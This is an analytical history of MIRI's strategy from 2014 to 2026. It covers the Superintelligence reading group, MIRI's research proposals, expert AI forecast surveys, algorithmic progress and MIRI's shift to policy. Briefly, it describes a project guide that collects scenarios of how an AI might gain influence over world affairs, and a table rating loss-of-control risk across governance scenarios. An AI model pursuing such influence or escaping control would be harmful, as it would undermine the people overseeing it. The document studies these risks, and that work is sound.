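Muehlhauser saw Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a rare chance to interest more researchers in strategy. MIRI planned to help promote the book and to release a reading guide so that more people would finish and benefit from it. When the book came out in the United States in September 2014, MIRI hosted Bostrom at the University of California, Berkeley, on his book tour, and Grace began a weekly reading group on LessWrong.

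The group started on 15 September and ran for 29 weeks. Each week Grace summarised about half a chapter, added notes and ideas for further research, and posted questions for discussion. MIRI intended to turn her notes into the final guide. Interest was high at first and then fell. LessWrong's *Reading Group* page lists 233 comments for the first week and 27 for the last. The first five posts averaged 147 comments and the last five about 20. One late exception was the week with 98 comments on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. These counts include Grace's own questions and don't show how many people read along silently or finished the book.

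In the last discussion, Grace's *Superintelligence 29* (2015), some participants thanked her for the summaries and the alternative views. She also asked whether anyone knew a good short summary of the case for caring about AI risk. One participant was surprised that none existed, and another suggested an essay on caring about the long term in general but wasn't sure it was good or short. This is only a few people's impression, but it conflicts somewhat with MIRI's belief in 2013 that the available introductions were already good.

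MIRI probably never published the final guide. In early 2015 it still planned to assemble the guide once the group had finished. Grace's last post linked only to the preliminary guide, and she noted that it listed a "mysterious 30th section" that the group never had. *2015 in review* lists the end of the group among the year's achievements but doesn't mention a guide.

### The June plan

By June, Muehlhauser was more confident that MIRI had been right to turn to mathematics. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) called for less public outreach and more Friendly AI research. MIRI would finish a few strategic projects and then do less of that work, leaving most of it to FHI. MIRI hoped that the Cambridge centre and the new Future of Life Institute (FLI) would contribute too, if they hired researchers.

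Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI had "tested and validated" its new focus. His strongest evidence was on public outreach, which FHI, the Cambridge centre and FLI were doing with the help of their university connections and continued to do after June. Public discussion of AI risk grew enormously in 2014, mainly because of Bostrom's book and warnings from people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, while MIRI did less outreach.

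The evidence for the mathematics was weaker. MIRI had made progress in many areas and felt nowhere near running out of problems, which Muehlhauser took as proof that the research agenda was highly tractable. This showed that MIRI could make progress on the problems it had chosen, but it didn't answer Steinhardt's argument in October that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. MIRI had also heard that AI researchers were beginning to ask what they and their students could do about the risk. This was encouraging, but it was second-hand, and researchers interested in technical work on AI safety would not necessarily be interested in MIRI's version of it.

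MIRI wanted to produce more research, recruit more researchers and raise more money. It hired two research fellows in 2014, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, but both joined in April, before the June plan, and no other fellow joined until Patrick LaVictoire in March 2015. Muehlhauser acknowledged that growth had fallen short of his goals and blamed a lack of staff to start new recruiting projects.

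MIRI also cut its research workshops from five in 2013 to one in 2014, because newcomers struggled to contribute to research at them and the staff needed time to write up existing results and recruit. Yet in its June plan, MIRI credited its workshops with finding both new researchers. Soares, for example, attended his first in December 2013 while working at Google, and MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards. In 2015 MIRI held six summer workshops, which led directly to two job offers.

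Other recruiting projects went better. MIRI published an overview of its technical problems and a study guide for students, and supported independent workshops called MIRIx. MIRIx grew to 14 active groups, and about 85 people had attended at least one workshop by early 2015. MIRI also planned to publish Yudkowsky's Sequences as a book in 2014, because its best contributors had read them, but the book came out in March 2015. The plan also included tutorials in many cities and possibly cash prizes for research, but the review of 2014 lists neither among the results.

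MIRI set a "stretch" fundraising goal of $1.7 million for the year and raised $1,237,557, about 73% of it. Muehlhauser called this far short of a very ambitious goal, and explained that soon after setting it, MIRI had decided to concentrate on recruiting, which he still thought was the right choice. It may have been, but recruiting had also missed its target, and the plan had listed heavy fundraising as one of MIRI's top goals.

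MIRI reduced its strategic research as planned. Two large studies from 2014 still needed finishing touches in early 2015. They were probably Grace's reports on Leo Szilard and on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed the dangers of combining DNA from different organisms. People sometimes cite Asilomar as a case of scientists heading off a risk in advance. According to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* page, Grace concluded that the conference seems to have improved laboratory safety, but that the feared dangers were fairly immediate and turned out to be practically nonexistent. Nobody had separately vetted these conclusions. If they are right, the conference, like Szilard's secrecy, is weak evidence that people can prepare for a danger decades away.

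After that, MIRI was willing to support strategic research only if it needed little management and donors had earmarked money for it. From 2015, MIRI's new strategic research appeared on Grace's separate project, AI Impacts. MIRI received $1,584,109 in contributions in 2015, of which donors had earmarked $80,480, or about 5%, for AI Impacts.

### Comparing 2014 with 2013

MIRI's own counts seem to show fewer papers and analyses on strategy in 2014, far more interviews and somewhat more technical research. Each comparison has a problem:

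| Output | 2013 | 2014 | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy papers and chapters | 12 | 5 | Two of the five are also in the 2013 list |
| Strategic analyses | 23 | 15 | Only the 2013 count separates short posts from long ones |
| Expert interviews | 16 | 54 | Nearly all of the 54 began in 2013 or early 2014 |
| Technical papers and reports | 10 | 14 | Seven of the ten were unusually short |

The two repeated papers are "Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement" and "Why We Need Friendly AI". The second went online in 2013 and appeared in a journal in early 2014, so MIRI could reasonably list it under either year, but adding the yearly totals counts it twice. Only three strategy papers were new to the 2014 list. "Racing to the Precipice" also appears twice, under 2013 and under 2015, the year a journal published it.

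The technical figures understate the growth in one respect. The seven short reports all came straight after a single workshop in December 2013, and MIRI left some papers supporting its new research overview out of the 2014 count because it did not announce them until 2015. On the other hand, one of the fourteen items counted as reports is a series of blog posts.

Donations are also hard to compare. MIRI raised slightly less in 2014 than in 2013, but the 2013 total included a gift of about $525,000 from Jed McCaleb, a technology entrepreneur. Excluding his gifts from both years, fundraising grew slightly. MIRI also changed its accounting method during 2014. The two annual reviews overlap, since the first covered March 2013 to February 2014 and the second covered calendar year 2014. Muehlhauser wrote the second as a single post, partly because he had decided that the five-part review of 2013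 took more effort than it was worth.

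## The proposed research projects and their questions from 2014 to 2026

In February 2014 MIRI also promised short descriptions of research projects for students. Many graduate students, though not professors, were asking Muehlhauser which papers would clarify the strategy of superintelligence. According to MIRI's February post, a few advisers had also told him that finding good topics for their students took a lot of their time, and that ready-made proposals would help. The idea was attractive for MIRI, which was about to cut its own strategic research, because a few pages of writing might lead someone else to do a year or more of work.

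Muehlhauser's main precedent was Nick Beckstead's philosophy dissertation on the importance of shaping the far future, which Beckstead wrote partly because of conversations with FHI. João Lourenço was writing a dissertation on moral enhancement, and Jeremy Miller was planning a thesis on universal measures of intelligence, both partly after talking with MIRI. But all three projects grew partly out of conversations, where an adviser can fit a topic to the student. They are decent evidence that students will take up such subjects, but weaker evidence that a written description is enough to recruit them.

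### From 25 questions to several hundred theses

Muehlhauser had already published a list of 25 questions in "Questions We Want Answered", part of his 2012 series *AI Risk and Opportunity*. Most were a single line, such as how AI risk compares with other existential risks, with no guidance on how to begin. He asked readers which three to five looked easiest. By the end of 2013, MIRI and its partners had done some work on at least three: arms races, economic models of self-improving systems, and what old predictions can teach forecasters. Wei Dai contributed notes to two others. He wondered whether different people should find new strategic insights and set the overall strategy, since people who did both might give too much weight to their own ideas.

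By May 2014 Muehlhauser was planning a much larger set of short proposals, for several hundred PhD theses or long papers. A couple of dozen were in computer science and the rest were in economics, history and other fields. He meant to write up a few in three to five pages each and leave the others at two sentences until someone promising asked for more. He had guessed in February that ten theses would produce one 2:1 update. At that rate, 300 theses would produce thirty, spread across all the open questions about strategy.

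His draft of the computer science projects began with surveys. He wanted more and larger surveys on when human-level AI would arrive, how fast takeoff would be and how it would affect society. He also proposed a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions, see a summary of each other's answers and answer again. Another survey would ask specialists how far their own subfield had come towards human performance over a given number of years.

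Other projects would measure how many researchers, how much money and how much computing power went into AI each year and in each earlier decade. These figures would supply part of what Grace's 2013 study lacked, since she had measured progress but not the effort behind it. Muehlhauser also wanted somebody to continue her study with algorithms chosen for their real-world importance rather than for how easy it was to find data on them.

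A historian could have taken up two of the remaining questions. One was which software projects governments monitor, and whether governments ever take over or destroy any of them. The other was whether any program had gone through a takeoff in one narrow field. The best candidate was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s to discover its own rules of thumb. According to a LessWrong post, *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, the program reportedly won a wargame championship and designed good integrated circuits, but Lenat never released the code. Muehlhauser found Lenat's descriptions too ambiguous to tell what had happened, and a student would probably have had the same trouble.

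### One project guide

Muehlhauser published a list of projects later in 2014, and he and co-authors wrote student guides to some of them. For example, House and Muehlhauser's *Project guide* on IQ and metacognition (the ability to monitor and correct one's own thinking) asks how well IQ predicts metacognition and how well it predicts "philosophical success", especially among people with extremely high IQs.

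MIRI cared about this because people might one day use repeated embryo selection to produce much more intelligent humans. If those humans had more processing power but no better judgement, they might speed up AI in general more than they sped up the work of making it safe. This risk is smaller if judgement rises with IQ.

In the first half of the project, the student would start from the psychologist Keith Stanovich's distinction between the algorithmic mind, roughly the processing power that IQ tests measure, and the reflective mind, which governs how a person uses that power. The student would ask Stanovich which tests he had not yet run, then give volunteers tasks on which a high IQ should help and tasks on which it should not. In the second half, the student would decide which philosophical positions count as correct, perhaps atheism, and look for a correlation between holding them and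 IQ.

House and Muehlhauser listed ten psychology journals that had published Stanovich, including *Thinking & Reasoning* and *Cognitive Psychology*, and pointed out that the paper did not need to mention AI. They suggested *Nature* and *Skeptical Inquirer*, among others, for the philosophical half. They admitted that they had no strong reasons to think their methods were the best.

The first half is a workable psychology project, but MIRI would learn only a little from it. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 13 of them. A student could find more at elite universities or in high-IQ societies, but those people also differ from other people in their schooling and interests.

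A bigger problem is that a correlation among living people does not show what embryo selection would do. If the correlation is 0.4 and the relationship is linear, people three standard deviations above average in IQ will be, on average, 1.2 standard deviations above average in metacognition. But some of the correlation may come from good schools, which could improve both. Selecting embryos for IQ would raise metacognition only to the extent that the same genes affect both, so the gain could be well below 1.2 standard deviations. Twin studies could help separate the effects of genes and schooling, but the guide does not suggest them. The simpler study would still be useful if it found no correlation, since that would support the original worry.

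I expect almost nothing from the philosophical half. In a survey of philosophers that the guide cites, 72.8% favoured atheism. If a student counts atheism as correct, a correlation between correct answers and IQ shows that intelligent people tend to agree with most philosophers. A reader who thinks those philosophers are wrong would draw the opposite conclusion from the same data. I also doubt that being right about God would predict being right about which values to give an AI.

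Grace and Muehlhauser's *Project guide* on how an AI might gain influence over world affairs follows nearly the same template. The student gathers concrete scenarios from experts, LessWrong readers and fiction, checks whether they are plausible and leaves out any that would be dangerous to publish. Grace and Muehlhauser hoped concrete scenarios would also make people take the risk more seriously. They warned that only a narrow range of journals would be likely to publish the result, a drawback for a student who needs publications.

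It is unclear whether any student wrote a thesis from one of these guides. Beckstead, Lourenço and Miller had begun their projects before Muehlhauser made the February promise, so their work can't be a result of it.

### Who reused the list

Other people did use the list, mostly as a source for their own lists. In November 2014 Grace's *Superintelligence 8*, a post for the reading group on Bostrom's book, suggested four topics for deeper research. She had taken them "almost entirely" from Muehlhauser's list, without looking into them further. One was how much of the reachable universe's matter and energy humanity could use. Another linked to the guide on paths to influence.

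AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* has 31 entries, which came from a January 2015 workshop on futures with many powerful AIs instead of one. It recommends Muehlhauser's list for further suggestions. AI Impacts marked about a third of the entries as concrete, meaning they were more likely to have specific questions and feasible methods. One of these would examine how far ahead leading software teams usually are and how often the lead changes, which anyone could begin to study from existing records.

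The Future of Life Institute drew on the list more directly. Its *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* thanks Muehlhauser for his list, and several of its questions closely match his May draft. It asks which technology projects governments monitor, shut down or nationalise, and how well people can inspect different kinds of AI as the systems grow. It also recommends continuing Grace's study with more attention to economic impact. The institute wrote the survey for potential grant applicants, so researchers who read Muehlhauser's questions there also had a possible source of funding, which MIRI's guides did not offer.

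### Expert forecasts

Of the projects in the May draft, researchers have most clearly carried out the larger expert surveys. The draft started from a poll that Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

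AI Impacts then surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes questions on most of what Muehlhauser had wanted to know, including three on the probability of an intelligence explosion. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the results of a different survey, from 2019. Newly contacted researchers gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, compared with 2058 in the 2016 survey. But among people from the 2016 survey who took part again, the date moved from 2062 to 2076.

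The largest of these surveys came in October 2023, when AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. Because of this 69-year gap, no single date from the survey represents what experts think, but the shift between surveys that used the same wording is still informative. According to its blog, AI Impacts reanalysed the survey in December 2024 and released its code.

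The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, tried a different design in June 2025, when it launched a panel of experts who answer new questions in repeated waves. Because the panel follows the same people, researchers can see who changes their mind and, later, who was right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

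The institute first reported this panel's forecast as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Introducing LEAP*, a commenter objected that the experts had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario fitted best, not the probability of that scenario. An expert who was certain that 23% of colleagues would say so would give the same answer as one who thought there was a 23% chance of everyone agreeing. The institute corrected its report.

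Forecasters' short-term accuracy has not yet shown whose long-term forecasts to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the 2025 predictions of people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those of people who expected it later. People who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Results from 2023 are also too old to describe opinion in late 2026, and more recent surveys ask somewhat different questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Anthropic's staff know the technology well, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to work there. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers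 sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Some forecasters now revise their views far more often than any large survey could. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) planned to do so every quarter.

### The pace of algorithmic progress

Muehlhauser had asked for a sequel to Grace's study that would cover important algorithms, and language models are now an obvious choice. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, analysed more than 200 results from models built between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, training becomes 2.8 times as efficient each year. The ends of the range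 correspond to 5.3 times and 1.8 times.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) then investigated where the gains had come from. Earlier work implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times as efficient over the period. When they tested individual inventions in small models and added estimates from other papers, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest seems to come from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over older networks grows with the amount of computing power used.

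This matters for Yudkowsky's question about returns on cognitive reinvestment. If the best algorithms help mainly on very large computers, an AI that improved its own software without getting more hardware would gain less than the reported rate of algorithmic progress suggests. Neither study counted the researchers behind the progress, so neither measures the return on research effort.

### How far AI speeds up AI research

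The May draft had to go back to Eurisko for a possible case of a program improving itself. By 2026 the practical question was how much AI was helping the people developing it. In Anthropic's survey, 59% of staff said that AI lets them finish a task it is well suited to in a quarter of the time or less. 26% of American adults who use AI at work said the same.

The overall speedup of research at Anthropic depends on how much of the work AI speeds up, so these answers do not mean that research there goes four times as fast. If AI cuts the time needed for half of a researcher's work by 75%, the whole job takes 62.5% as long, a speedup of 1.6. If it does this for 80% of the work, the speedup is 2.5. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the remaining 20% would limit the speedup to 5. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of what they do now, so many of them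 foresee something close to this last case. Waiting for experiments to finish, or for computers to become free, could reduce all these speedups.

Self-reports can also be badly wrong. In an experiment in early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers. Afterwards the programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer when they could use it. The tools were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the slowdown is little evidence about the present. The programmers' error is still a good reason to want measurements from inside the companies instead of impressions.

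METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute because people disagreed about what tests of AI's research ability implied. Eight specialists and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, predicted how much progress would speed up under several hypothetical conditions. Eighteen people are too few to settle the disagreement, but asking for predictions under stated conditions is close to Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal that each side commit to explicit growth curves.

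### MIRI's move to policy

MIRI made technical research its main work in 2013 and changed course in 2023. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained that MIRI thought technical research on AI safety was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. But policy-makers had become more willing to discuss the danger since the release of ChatGPT. MIRI would now seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people, and explain its views to a broad audience. It would continue some research at a lower priority.

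This reversed MIRI's 2013 decision to leave most outreach to others. Many readers on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed the change, though one asked whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could do such different work. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only discourage people from doing technical research.

The new course brought MIRI back to strategic questions. In May 2025 its Technical Governance Team published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which contains about 400 research questions. The team arranged most of them under four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI, and rated the danger of each:

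| Scenario | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to stop AI development, then halt it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

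The ratings are the team's judgements, not the results of a model. The team favours the first scenario, though it concedes that a halt would be hard to arrange and would delay AI's benefits. Its questions about this scenario include which computers inspectors would need to monitor and how governments could use controls on specialised chips to enforce the halt.

Some of the questions resemble those of 2014. Muehlhauser had asked whether governments take over software projects, and the team asks how a US national project could absorb companies' projects. But he mostly wanted to find out what would happen, while the team has already decided which outcome it wants and largely asks how to achieve it. That makes its questions more useful to officials who share its view of the danger, but less useful for testing that view. The team wrote for the American national security community and governance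 researchers, and acknowledged that many of the questions were still "one or two steps removed from well-scoped research projects".
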